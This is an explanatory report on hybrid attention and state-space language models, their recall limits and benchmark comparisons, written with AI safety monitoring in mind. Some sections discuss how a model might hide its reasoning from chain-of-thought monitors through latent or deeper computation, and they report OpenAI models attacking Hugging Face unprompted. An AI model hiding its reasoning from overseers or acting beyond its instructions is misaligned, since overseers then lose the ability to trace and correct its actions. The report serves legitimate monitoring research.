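# Hybrid attention and state-space models in production as an early warning of a shift away from the transformer

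## Transformers, hybrid models and what would count as a shift

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which the processing of each token can draw directly on every earlier token. Since 2024, a growing number of developers have released hybrid models, which keep this direct access in a minority of their layers. The other layers use a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation. The largest hybrid is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Researchers developed most of today's methods for inspecting and monitoring AI systems on transformers, so the spread of hybrids raises the question of whether a larger change is coming and whether those methods would still work after it.

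### How a transformer layer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer and tested it on machine translation. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, around a hundred in the biggest models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, an idea that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Many interpretability tools measure it. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

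Attention itself works like a soft lookup. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which gives one score per token. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output for token t is then the weighted sum of the values:

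output(t) = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + wₜ·vₜ

A layer runs dozens of these lookups in parallel, each in its own "head". If page 2 of a contract names the tenant and page 200 refers to "the tenant", a head can put almost all its weight on the name and copy it forward intact, however many pages lie between.

Many recent models also use a mixture of experts (MoE), which splits the feed-forward part into sub-networks, or experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. For each token, Kimi K3 runs 16 of its 896 routed experts and so uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. MoE is independent of hybrid attention, but developers tend to introduce the two together, which makes it hard to tell which one a gain came from.

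### The cost of looking back

When a transformer processes a prompt, its attention mechanism compares each token with all the tokens before it. Each attention head makes about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens, about two million for 2,000 tokens, and about 500 billion for a million tokens. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

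Writing takes less computation per step because the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them. Each new token then requires a single pass over the cache, which takes computation proportional to the length of the text so far. But the cache has to stay in the chip's memory the whole time, and it grows with every token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, identifies this growth as what limits how many texts a chip can process at once.

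In 2017, attention had advantages over recurrent networks, which had been the standard. Recurrent networks had to work through a text in order, and a signal from an early word had to pass through every intermediate step to reach a late one. Attention connected any two positions directly and let the hardware process all positions in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* pointed out that it also took less computation when the text had fewer tokens than the vectors had numbers, as sentences in translation nearly always did. That condition no longer holds. According to Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, the model's vectors have 7,168 numbers and its texts can run to 1,048,576 tokens, about 146 times as many.

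### Recurrent layers and the hybrid stack

A recurrent layer carries a fixed-size block of numbers, called a state, and updates it each time a token arrives. The current token's query reads only from this state, not from a record of individual earlier tokens, so the work per token is the same at the millionth token as at the tenth. The two families that matter for today's hybrids are state-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba-2, which derive from the mathematics of linear dynamical systems, and linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

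In a typical design, according to *What Broke & Why*, the state of one head is a matrix of about 128 by 128, or 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention head of the same width stores 256 numbers for every token, 128 for the key and 128 for the value. Its cache becomes larger than the state after 64 tokens, and at a million tokens it is more than 15,000 times as large.

A state of that size can hold roughly 128 separate associations per head, so over a long text the layer has to compress and loses some details. By page 200, it may have lost the tenant's name. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for mixing linear and full attention: models with linear attention alone may lose some of the ability to retrieve exact details from far back, and a few layers of full attention preserve it.

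A hybrid model combines recurrent and attention layers in one stack. Its layer ratio is the number of recurrent layers for each attention layer. Qwen3-Next, the main example used by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, has a ratio of 3:1. Its stack consists of twelve groups, each with three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer, for a total of 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers. Each token's vector passes through all 48. The recurrent layers add information from a compressed summary of the preceding text, while the attention layers add information directly from the earlier tokens.

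Raschka finds the ratio more informative than the label "hybrid", and it does determine what share of the layers have a cache that grows with the text. At a ratio of r:1, that share is one layer in r + 1, so a quarter of the layers at 3:1 and an eighth at the 7:1 that *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) reports for the model Ring-2.5-1T. The total cache still grows, but more slowly. If the attention layers are otherwise alike, a 3:1 hybrid needs as much cache for a text of 400,000 tokens as a pure transformer of the same depth needs for 100,000. The remaining attention layers also still require computation that grows with the square of the text's length.

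### Why safety researchers watch the architecture

One reason is interpretability, the effort to work out what a model computes by examining its internals. The transformer shaped much of this field, because researchers could inspect its attention weights and use its residual stream as a common place to take measurements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists transfer beyond transformers among its open problems. It also describes earlier work on recurrent networks, in which researchers around 2015 found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Recurrence is therefore no barrier to understanding in principle, but the newer tools have to be adapted and checked, which takes time.

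How much time is hard to say, but there are signs that interpretability research lags behind. Transformers have a broad set of steering methods, which change a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors, whereas for state-space models interpretability has brought few practical improvements, according to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026). Developers had been shipping hybrids for about two years when *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) appeared in November 2026. It traced how hybrids look up a fact and found that the recurrent layers build the query that the attention layers then use. It describes itself as the first known work to separate the two roles.

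There is also evidence on the other side. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred tools such as a truthfulness probe from one model to another using a simple map between the two residual streams. They fitted the map on unlabelled prompts and tested 110 pairs of models from five families. Hybrids usually have a residual stream too, so tools that read only from it may be easy to port. The method doesn't help with tools that depend on the contents of a recurrent state. The residual stream itself can also change. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how K3 replaces the ordinary running sum with a scheme in which a layer selects from the outputs of earlier layers.

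The other reason is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it answers. Developers and outside investigators read it for signs of misbehaviour. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) cites a policy researcher who said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

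*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can reveal its thinking because of how the transformer passes information. Inside the model, information flows upward through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom again only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. Any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the text, which people can by default understand because models learn to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues do not take this as a guarantee, since a model could do the incriminating part of its thinking inside the layers and write down only the harmless part. Still, the argument ties a safety method to a particular architecture more tightly than anything in interpretability does, and it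 fails if a design lets results flow back down without being written out.

### Three meanings of an architectural shift

People use "a shift away from the transformer" for at least three different events, and they have different consequences for safety work.

(a) In a partial replacement, layers that need less compute replace some of the attention in an otherwise standard transformer stack. The model still has a residual stream, feed-forward layers and a written chain of thought, but some interpretability tools need rework.

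(b) The end of attention would mean that models have no attention layers and hold all information about the preceding text in fixed-size states. Tools that analyse attention heads would not work on such models.

(c) The model can reason at length without writing anything down, so its chain of thought may no longer show the steps that matter.

The deployed hybrids all replace attention only in part. The question here is whether this partial replacement predicts long hidden computation or the end of attention, and it could easily predict one and not the other.

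The word "recurrent" is applied to both hybrids and hidden reasoning, but it describes different mechanisms. In a hybrid, a recurrent layer carries its state from one token to the next. In the designs that worry monitoring researchers most, the output of higher layers returns to lower ones as raw numbers. Meta's experimental COCONUT does this instead of writing out reasoning steps.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed a way to measure the difference. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through a human-readable step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues developed a version that anyone can calculate from a model's design in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). For a model that reasons in text, the depth of a whole session equals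 the depth of a single pass through the stack, since each written token resets the count. For a COCONUT-style model, it is the depth of a pass multiplied by the number of hidden steps. Sheffield and colleagues also found that K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers and called the cause "somewhat concerning". The two kinds of recurrence are distinct, but a hybrid's layers still affect its opaque serial depth.

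Hidden computation can also grow without a hybrid model. In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI's Astra model is a looped transformer, which passes its vectors through some of the same layers more than once. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is at most a short step toward more hidden computation. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, and found them divided on whether models that reason internally will displace those that reason in text.

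### What makes a sign an early warning

Intelligence agencies use a method called Indications and Warning for questions like this, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it to AI. Analysts first list indicators, which are things they would expect to see if the event were coming. They then watch for indications, which are documented cases of those things happening, and agree on responses before the situation becomes critical. For architectures, a rising layer ratio could be an indicator, and the release of a model with a ratio of 7:1 could be an indication.

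A sign is useful as an early warning if it comes far enough before the event to leave time to adapt the tools, is observable, and has a known rate of false alarms. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, meet the second condition because their architecture is public. The companies behind the strongest closed models mostly keep their architectures secret, and Sheffield and colleagues could only guess at the depth of those models.

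The reliability of an early warning sign depends heavily on its false alarms, which people often overlook. Suppose 10 of 100 promising new architectures displace the old one, and a certain sign appears in 9 of those 10 cases but also in 27 of the 90 failures. Displacement then follows the sign one time in four (9 out of 36). If the sign had appeared in only 3 of the 90 failures, displacement would follow it three times in four (9 out of 12).

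These numbers are invented. *On the Resurgence of Recurrent Models for Long Sequences* (2024) recounts how transformers overtook recurrent networks after 2017, but language modelling has had few other shifts that large, so a real rate is hard to estimate.

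## How recurrent layers store the past

Hybrid models could work without their remaining attention layers only if the recurrent layers could store everything the model needs from the earlier text. How much these layers can store depends on the size of their state and the rule that updates it. Researchers have revised that rule several times since 2020, mostly to fix a fault in an earlier version.

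In every version, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token, as in ordinary attention. The state S is a matrix with d_k rows and d_v columns, where d_k is the number of entries in a key and d_v the number in a value. To store a value under a key, the layer adds to the state the outer product kvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is k_i v_j. To read the state with a query, the layer computes o = Sᵀq. If the key has length 1 and the state was empty before the value was stored, a query identical to the key returns exactly v, and a query at right angles to the key returns zero.

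### Linear attention and decay

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, removed the softmax from attention. The weight of each earlier token is then simply the product of its key with the current query, and the output is the sum of all (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ. Since the query only multiplies each term, the layer can add up the products of keys and values first and apply the query afterwards. With the softmax this is impossible, because the exponential of q·k doesn't split into one part for the query and one for the key. The running sum is the state:

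Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

This avoids the quadratic cost of attention, and Katharopoulos and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 4,000 times when generating very long sequences.

Linear attention cannot remove anything from its state, so values stored under the same key add up. For example, with keys and values of length 2, storing v₁ = (1, 4) under the key (1, 0) sets the first row of an empty state to (1, 4). If v₂ = (5, 10) is then stored under the same key, as might happen when an amendment to a contract names a new tenant, the first row becomes (6, 14). A query for the tenant now returns v₁ + v₂, which is neither the old tenant nor the new one.

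State-space models arrived at almost the same formula from control engineering, where engineers describe a system by a state that changes as a linear function of its previous value and the new input. Mamba (2023) made the coefficients of that function depend on the current token, so that a layer could keep some inputs and skip others. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, then showed that state-space models and attention are closely related. Their Mamba-2 multiplies the whole old state of a head by a single number before it adds the new pair:

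Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The layer computes the decay aₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. Decays compound, so if aₜ stays at 0.99, a stored value keeps 37% of its strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. A layer therefore has to learn to set aₜ very close to 1 for text it should keep, and it can lower aₜ toward 0 when, for example, a new document begins. Lightning Attention, the recurrent layer in the Ling 2.5 model, is a related but simpler design in which the decay is fixed instead of computed from the token.

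Decay keeps the state from growing without limit, but it weakens everything in it at once. In the example, a decay of 0.5 at the second write gives (5.5, 12), which still contains half of the old tenant's value. The strength of every other fact in the state is also halved.

### The delta rule and its gated versions

The delta rule corrects the one entry that needs correcting. The layer first looks up what the state currently returns for the new key, then subtracts this from the new value and writes only the difference:

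Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Rearranged, this is

Sₜ = (I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first term erases what the state held under kₜ, and the second writes the new value. The write strength bₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how complete the replacement is. In the example the state returns (1, 4) for the key, the difference from v₂ is (4, 6), and adding it to the first row gives (5, 10). With b = 1 the layer thus returns exactly v₂. With b = 0.5 it would return (3, 7), halfway between the two.

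The delta rule dates from 1960, when engineers used it to train simple adaptive filters, and a layer called DeltaNet brought it to linear attention in 2021. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain the rule as a step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. The state acts as a small linear model that predicts values from keys, and each token adjusts the state to reduce the squared error of that prediction. In this view, plain linear attention also takes gradient steps, but its objective has no minimum, so the state can keep growing.

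What DeltaNet lacks is a way to clear out many old entries together. Gated DeltaNet adds Mamba-2's decay:

Sₜ = aₜ(I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜᵀ

If aₜ is 1, this is the delta rule. If aₜ is close to 0, the layer wipes the state and starts again with the current token.

In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) examined why a layer needs both mechanisms. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, hid one item in a long filler text and asked the models to retrieve it. When the filler was repetitive and 8,000 tokens long, there was little else to store, so the test mainly measured how long a model could retain the item. DeltaNet found it 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 only 30.4%, because its decay had eroded the item. With 4,000 tokens of real essays as filler, the state filled up with other material. DeltaNet dropped to 18.6%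 and Mamba-2 reached 56.2%, while Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%. With 8,000 tokens of essays, however, Gated DeltaNet found the item only 29.6% of the time.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer in Kimi K3, refines the decay. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, replaced the single number aₜ with a separate decay for each channel of the key, which means for each row of the state:

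Sₜ = (I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)Diag(aₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here Diag(aₜ) is a matrix with the decays on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Kimi Linear uses keys of length 128, so each head has 128 decays, whereas each Gated DeltaNet head has one. Some rows of the state can hold information for thousands of tokens while others lose it quickly.

The following table applies each rule to the same state, which holds (1, 4) under the key (1, 0) and an unrelated value, (10, 5), under the key (0, 1). The layer then writes (5, 10) under (1, 0).

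| Update rule | Returned for (1, 0) | Returned for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (6, 14) | (10, 5) |
| Mamba-2, a = 0.5 | (5.5, 12) | (5, 2.5) |
| Delta rule, b = 1 | (5, 10) | (10, 5) |
| Gated DeltaNet, a = 0.5, b = 1 | (5, 10) | (5, 2.5) |
| KDA, decays 0.5 and 1, b = 1 | (5, 10) | (10, 5) |

Whether per-channel decay improves recall depends on the test. The *Kimi Linear* report compared small two-layer models on reversing a sequence, recalling pairs and simulating stacks. KDA had the highest accuracy on all three as texts grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and Mamba-2 failed all of them. But when Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, KDA came last of six designs. It got 48.5% of the tokens right, against 88.0% for Gated DeltaNet and 91.4% for plain linear attention. Many of KDA's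 channels had never learned a decay close enough to 1, so they kept erasing what the task required. In the same study's language tests, KDA was the strongest recurrent layer overall. Finer control over forgetting may help with ordinary text, most of which a model can safely drop, but hurt when every token must be kept.

Work on the rule continues. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, which a single bₜ controls together in the earlier versions.

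### Training in chunks

A model generates text one token at a time, so a step-by-step update adds no delay. During training, however, the whole text is available from the start, and a GPU is fast only if it can work on many tokens at once, preferably by multiplying large matrices, for which it has special circuits. A layer that updates its state 4,096 times in a row for a text of 4,096 tokens leaves most of the GPU idle.

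Linear attention could avoid this by computing every query-key product directly, as a transformer does, but that brings back the quadratic cost. The practical solution lies in between. The training program cuts the text into chunks of C tokens, usually 64 or 128, and passes the state only from one chunk to the next. For the r-th token in a chunk, the output is

oᵣ = S₀ᵀqᵣ + the sum of (qᵣ·kᵢ)vᵢ over the tokens i = 1 … r of the chunk

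where S₀ is the state at the start of the chunk. The first term covers everything before the chunk and the second covers the chunk itself. Neither requires the states in between, so the GPU can compute all the outputs of a chunk together as a few matrix multiplications. The state for the next chunk is S₀ plus the sum of all kᵢvᵢᵀ, which is one more multiplication.

For 4,096 tokens and chunks of 64, the program takes 64 steps in sequence instead of 4,096. It compares about 133,000 pairs of tokens, against 8.4 million if it compared every token with all the earlier ones. The result matches that of the step-by-step update, apart from rounding.

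The delta rule resisted this trick for some years, because what a token writes depends on what the state returned a moment earlier. Yang and colleagues found a way around it in their work on parallel training. Call the difference that token r writes uᵣ. Within a chunk, these differences satisfy

uᵣ = bᵣ(vᵣ − S₀ᵀkᵣ − the sum of (kᵢ·kᵣ)uᵢ over the earlier tokens i of the chunk)

Each uᵣ depends only on earlier ones, so the equations form a triangular system that a computer can solve quickly. Once the differences are computed, the rest proceeds as in linear attention, with uᵢ in place of vᵢ. DeltaNet had been limited to small experiments, but the new algorithm made it possible to train a version with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet, which adds decay, trained about as fast as DeltaNet, and both were only slightly slower than Mamba-2.

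The method works because the new state is a linear function of the old one, plus a term that doesn't depend on it. *ParaTTT* (2026) points out that the state at the end of a chunk is therefore the same kind of function of the state at its start, so the program can skip computing the states between. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM had to process text in order because their gates depended on the previous state through a nonlinear function. In Mamba-2 and its successors, the decays and write strengths depend only on the layer's input.

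Chunking also lets a layer store more. The original Mamba used a parallel scan instead, which combines updates in pairs and then pairs of pairs. The scan needs few steps, but the chip must produce the full state for every token, so the state must be small enough to fit into the chip's fastest memory. A chunked program produces the state only once per chunk, which makes larger states practical. Dao and Gu report that the core layer of Mamba-2 runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's.

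Per-channel decay complicates the calculation because the program has to divide by accumulated decays, which can become extremely small and make rounding errors grow. Zhang and colleagues restricted the form of KDA's update to keep these errors manageable, which also removes several matrix multiplications per chunk.

Deployed models switch between the two modes. Kimi K3, for example, uses the chunked calculation to read a prompt and the step-by-step rule to write, according to a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each step takes roughly 7D² arithmetic operations per head for a state of D by D numbers, or about 115,000 when D = 128.

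The fixed size has a drawback for companies that serve many users and like to store the processed form of a shared prompt, such as a long set of instructions, for reuse. A KV cache can be cut off at any token, but a recurrent state can't be rolled back because later tokens have overwritten it. The serving software vLLM therefore saves copies of K3's state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so memory use still grows somewhat with the length of the text.

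### How much a fixed state can hold

The two-dimensional example also shows where recall begins to fail. A state with two rows has room for two keys at right angles. Suppose it holds (5, 10) under (1, 0) and (10, 5) under (0, 1), and the layer uses the delta rule to write (16, 10) under a third key, (0.6, 0.8). A query with the third key returns the correct value, but the write also changed both rows, so queries with the first two keys return (8, 10) and (14, 5). Any third key would have changed at least one of the stored values, because every direction in a plane overlaps with at least one of the first two keys.

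The same cause limits a head with 128 rows to roughly 128 separate associations. Two random keys of length 1 in d_k dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d_k, so in plain linear attention n stored pairs add noise of about √(n/d_k) times the size of a value. With d_k = 128, the noise is as large as the value itself at 128 pairs and ten times as large at 12,800. *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026) uses older theory of associative memories to reach the same conclusion, that recall degrades rapidly once the number of stored tokens passes the order of d_k.

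Better update rules and better keys can reduce the noise, but they can't remove the limit. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model with a fixed-size state, whatever its update rule. If a model has to read and then repeat L random tokens from a vocabulary of D, there are D to the power L possible texts. The model has only its state to copy from, so it can't produce more different copies than the state has possible values. If the state has fewer than L·log₂(D) − 1 bits, the model fails on more than half of the texts. This bound doesn't apply to a transformer, because its cache grows with L.

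Under this bound, a state of 128 by 128 numbers with 32 bits each can hold 524,288 bits, enough in principle for about 35,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Real layers hold far less. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave small models a list of random key-value pairs and then tested their recall of the values. Across several designs, the models recalled about one value correctly for every 32 numbers in the state. Adding parameters or rearranging the heads made little difference as long as the state stayed the same size. Accuracy fell gradually as the list grew, as one would expect from accumulating noise.

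At that rate, a 128-by-128 head could recall about 500 pairs, more than the 128 that fit without interference. This is possible because the right token only has to score higher than the other candidates, which it can do even when the retrieved value is fairly noisy.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested their rule at a realistic size. They predicted that, with a vocabulary of 32,000, one layer with the state size of their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on lists that gradually grew to 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs (84%), and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. DeltaNet's result is high for one layer, but in a text of a million tokens it comes to one pair for every 290 tokens. A larger state only lets the layer recall more pairs before it fails.

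Models trained in the ordinary way do much worse than this. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. When the list had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba also did worse than the transformer at copying natural text, even when its state had, in principle, enough bits to store the text.

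Lindqvist and Orvieto trace part of this gap to training. Their DeltaNet language model, with about 340 million parameters, predicted 56% of the tokens correctly when it saw a 2,048-token passage for the second time. With a 4,096-token passage, accuracy fell to around 50%, about the same as when the model had not seen the passage before. After extra training on copying, the same architecture with the same state size reached 99.8%, but its accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from 49% to 22%.

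A milder treatment, applied in the final fifth of training, worked better. It repeated some sentences and gave extra weight to tokens that depend on distant text. Normal training does little to teach a model exact recall, because only 1.7% of the tokens in the text sample completed a rare word pair that had occurred earlier. With the treatment, the recurrent models matched a normally trained softmax model at predicting repeated rare pairs over long distances, though their general prediction became modestly worse. The same treatment also improved the softmax model.

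*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) also finds that training can fix much of what looks like an architectural weakness. It lists the cases in which a model still needs attention: more items than the state can hold, distances longer than those in training, and questions that were unpredictable when the layer processed the text.

A recurrent layer has to compress what it reads before later input shows which details will be needed. Jelassi and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of a lookup task. When the search key came before the text, recurrent models performed perfectly even on texts longer than those in training, because they could ignore everything that didn't match the key. When the key came after the text, they did poorly on longer inputs. A user who uploads a long contract and then asks about one clause creates the second situation.

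### How an attention layer restores exact recall

An attention layer can select tokens after the query arrives, because its cache still holds every token. The softmax also makes the selection sharp. Suppose the matching key scores 12 and 1,000 other keys score 2 each. If the weights were proportional to the scores, as in linear attention, the match would receive 0.6% of the total. The softmax exponentiates the scores first, so the match receives 96%. With a million other keys at the same score, it would receive only 2%, so attention also needs clearer matches in longer texts. But the item remains in the cache, and a sharper query can still retrieve it.

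A model needs few full-attention layers. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the second layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet and one just past the middle with full attention. Accuracy at extracting facts from web pages rose from 49.5% to 71.0%. A few are enough because all later layers, including the recurrent ones, can use what an attention layer adds to the residual stream.

The two kinds of layer can also take over other work from each other. Attention by itself doesn't track word order, so transformers usually add position information to the queries and keys. Kimi Linear leaves this information out of its attention layers and relies on its recurrent layers to track order for the whole model, since KDA's decays already make recent tokens count for more than distant ones. Some retrieval also happens outside attention. In four of the hybrids that *The Key Handoff* (2026)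 examined, recurrent layers after the last attention layer retrieved information from their own states.

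## What hybrids gain and lose against full attention

A few attention layers restore much of the recall that recurrent layers lose, but a useful model also has to answer factual questions, write code and solve problems. Released models are a poor guide to how well hybrids do these tasks, because developers usually change the data, the size and the training recipe along with the architecture. Matched comparisons avoid this by training two architectures on the same data with the same budget. Four of them, published between 2024 and 2026, provide most of the evidence.

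### Scores in matched comparisons

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) trained a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, for *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. Earlier matched comparisons had stopped below 3 billion. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers and only four attention layers. The *Kimi Linear* report compared mixture-of-experts models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Its baseline used multi-head latent attention (MLA), a form of full attention that compresses the keys and values it stores. The hybrid replaced three of every four MLA layers with KDA.

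Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta trained many smaller models to test one design choice at a time (*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, 2026). Merrill, Li and colleagues built a hybrid version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026).

The scores in the table are percentages from before any fine-tuning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version.

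| Comparison | Parameters | Training tokens | Layer ratio | Test | Baseline | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waleffe and colleagues | 8 billion | 3.5 trillion | 6:1 | Average of 12 tasks | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| | | | | MMLU | 50.1 | 53.6 |
| *Kimi Linear* | 48 billion (3 billion active) | 1.4 trillion | 3:1 | MMLU | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| | | | | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Bae and colleagues | 1 billion | 60 billion | 5.5:1 | Average accuracy | 52.0 | 53.3 |
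| Merrill and colleagues | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 3:1 | MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 |

The hybrid scores one to five points higher in every row, but the gains are uneven across subjects. In the Kimi comparison, the two models tied at 54.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the hybrid led by only 0.2 points on the easier GSM8K.

In the NVIDIA study, the result depended on the length of training. The hybrid scored below the transformer on MMLU early on, matched it after about 1.5 trillion tokens and then scored higher. The pure Mamba-2 model was 17 points behind the transformer after a run of 1.1 trillion tokens but only 1.4 points behind after a run of 3.5 trillion. Waleffe and colleagues traced the early gap to the format of the test. When they left out the list of options and scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the pure Mamba-2 model did about as well as the transformer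 even in the shorter run. It had learned the facts but not yet how to match an answer to its letter. A short experiment can therefore understate what recurrent layers can do.

Comparisons from small experiments also may not hold at other settings. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compared several designs at 350 million parameters and 15 billion tokens and found no single ranking. A KDA hybrid trained with the Muon optimiser had the lowest loss, while a pure Gated DeltaNet model trained with the AdamW optimiser ran fastest.

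Bae and colleagues got most of the hybrid's gain over the transformer without recurrence, by using another kind of layer that takes less computation than full attention. They trained a model with three full-attention layers and 13 layers of sliding-window attention, which reads only the most recent 512 tokens and a few at the start of the text. With equal computation for every model, it reached an average accuracy of 53.8%, against 54.0% for the hybrid and 52.0% for the transformer. The recurrent layers made a larger difference after fine-tuning. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, the hybrid scored 54.9 and the sliding-window model 48.6.

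The Olmo comparison tests the same point at a larger scale, because three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 already use sliding-window attention. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer tokens and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of pretraining, it was behind on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general questions (66.8 against 68.5). It led in all five subject areas after a further training stage, but the team also filtered the data slightly and doubled the batch size for that stage, so the architecture may not explain the whole change.

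It is not obvious why a hybrid should do better on a test of knowledge. Merrill and colleagues point to state tracking, which means following a quantity through many successive changes. The delta rule multiplies the value stored under a key by 1 − b before it writes the new one. With b between 0 and 1, the old value can only shrink. Olmo Hybrid lets b go up to 2, so the factor can be as low as −1, which reverses the sign of the stored value. A layer can then follow a light switch through any number of flips by storing 1 for "on" and reversing the sign at each flip. Transformers can't do this reliably on texts of arbitrary length.

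Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can also solve some problems, related to running code, that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They argue that this extra power makes training more efficient even on unrelated tasks. The extra power can't be the only cause of the gains, because Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Mamba-2 hybrid also beat their baselines and neither allows the change of sign.

### How much attention to keep

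Two of the studies also varied the layer ratio. The Kimi team trained 16-layer models with equal computation and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Bae and colleagues measured the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and average accuracy of models with a billion parameters.

| Layer ratio | Perplexity, *Kimi Linear* | Loss, Bae and colleagues | Accuracy, Bae and colleagues |
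|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 5.77 | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| 1:1 | 5.66 | 2.725 | 54.0% |
| 3:1 | 5.65 | 2.733 | 54.0% |
| 5:1 | – | 2.735 | 53.3% |
| 7:1 | 5.70 | – | – |
| 12:1 | – | 2.741 | 53.1% |
| 15:1 | 5.82 | – | – |
| No attention | – | 2.758 | 52.3% |

The 0.01 difference in perplexity between 1:1 and 3:1 is too small to decide between them, but at 3:1 half as many layers have a growing cache. *What Broke & Why* describes 3:1 as a sweet spot that the Kimi, Olmo and Qwen teams found independently. The NVIDIA team settled on 6:1 after its own small-scale tests, so the best ratio probably depends on the recurrent layer and on how much weight a developer gives to cost.

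Quality falls when a model has little or no attention. With a single attention layer left, the Kimi hybrid did worse than full attention, and in Meta's study the model without any attention had the highest loss. *What Broke & Why* reports that removing the recurrent layers raised perplexity by a factor of more than 35,000, and removing the attention layers raised it by a factor of about 82. Either change would make a model useless. These results give developers no quality-related reason to remove the last attention layers, so the spread of hybrids isn't by itself a sign that attention will disappear.

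The position of the attention layers matters as well as their number. Bae and colleagues found that putting an attention layer at the front of the stack made hybrids worse than either pure design, and that spreading attention layers through the middle worked best. They got even better results by running attention and Mamba heads side by side within a layer. The Kimi team preferred to alternate whole layers because this made the software simpler and training more stable.

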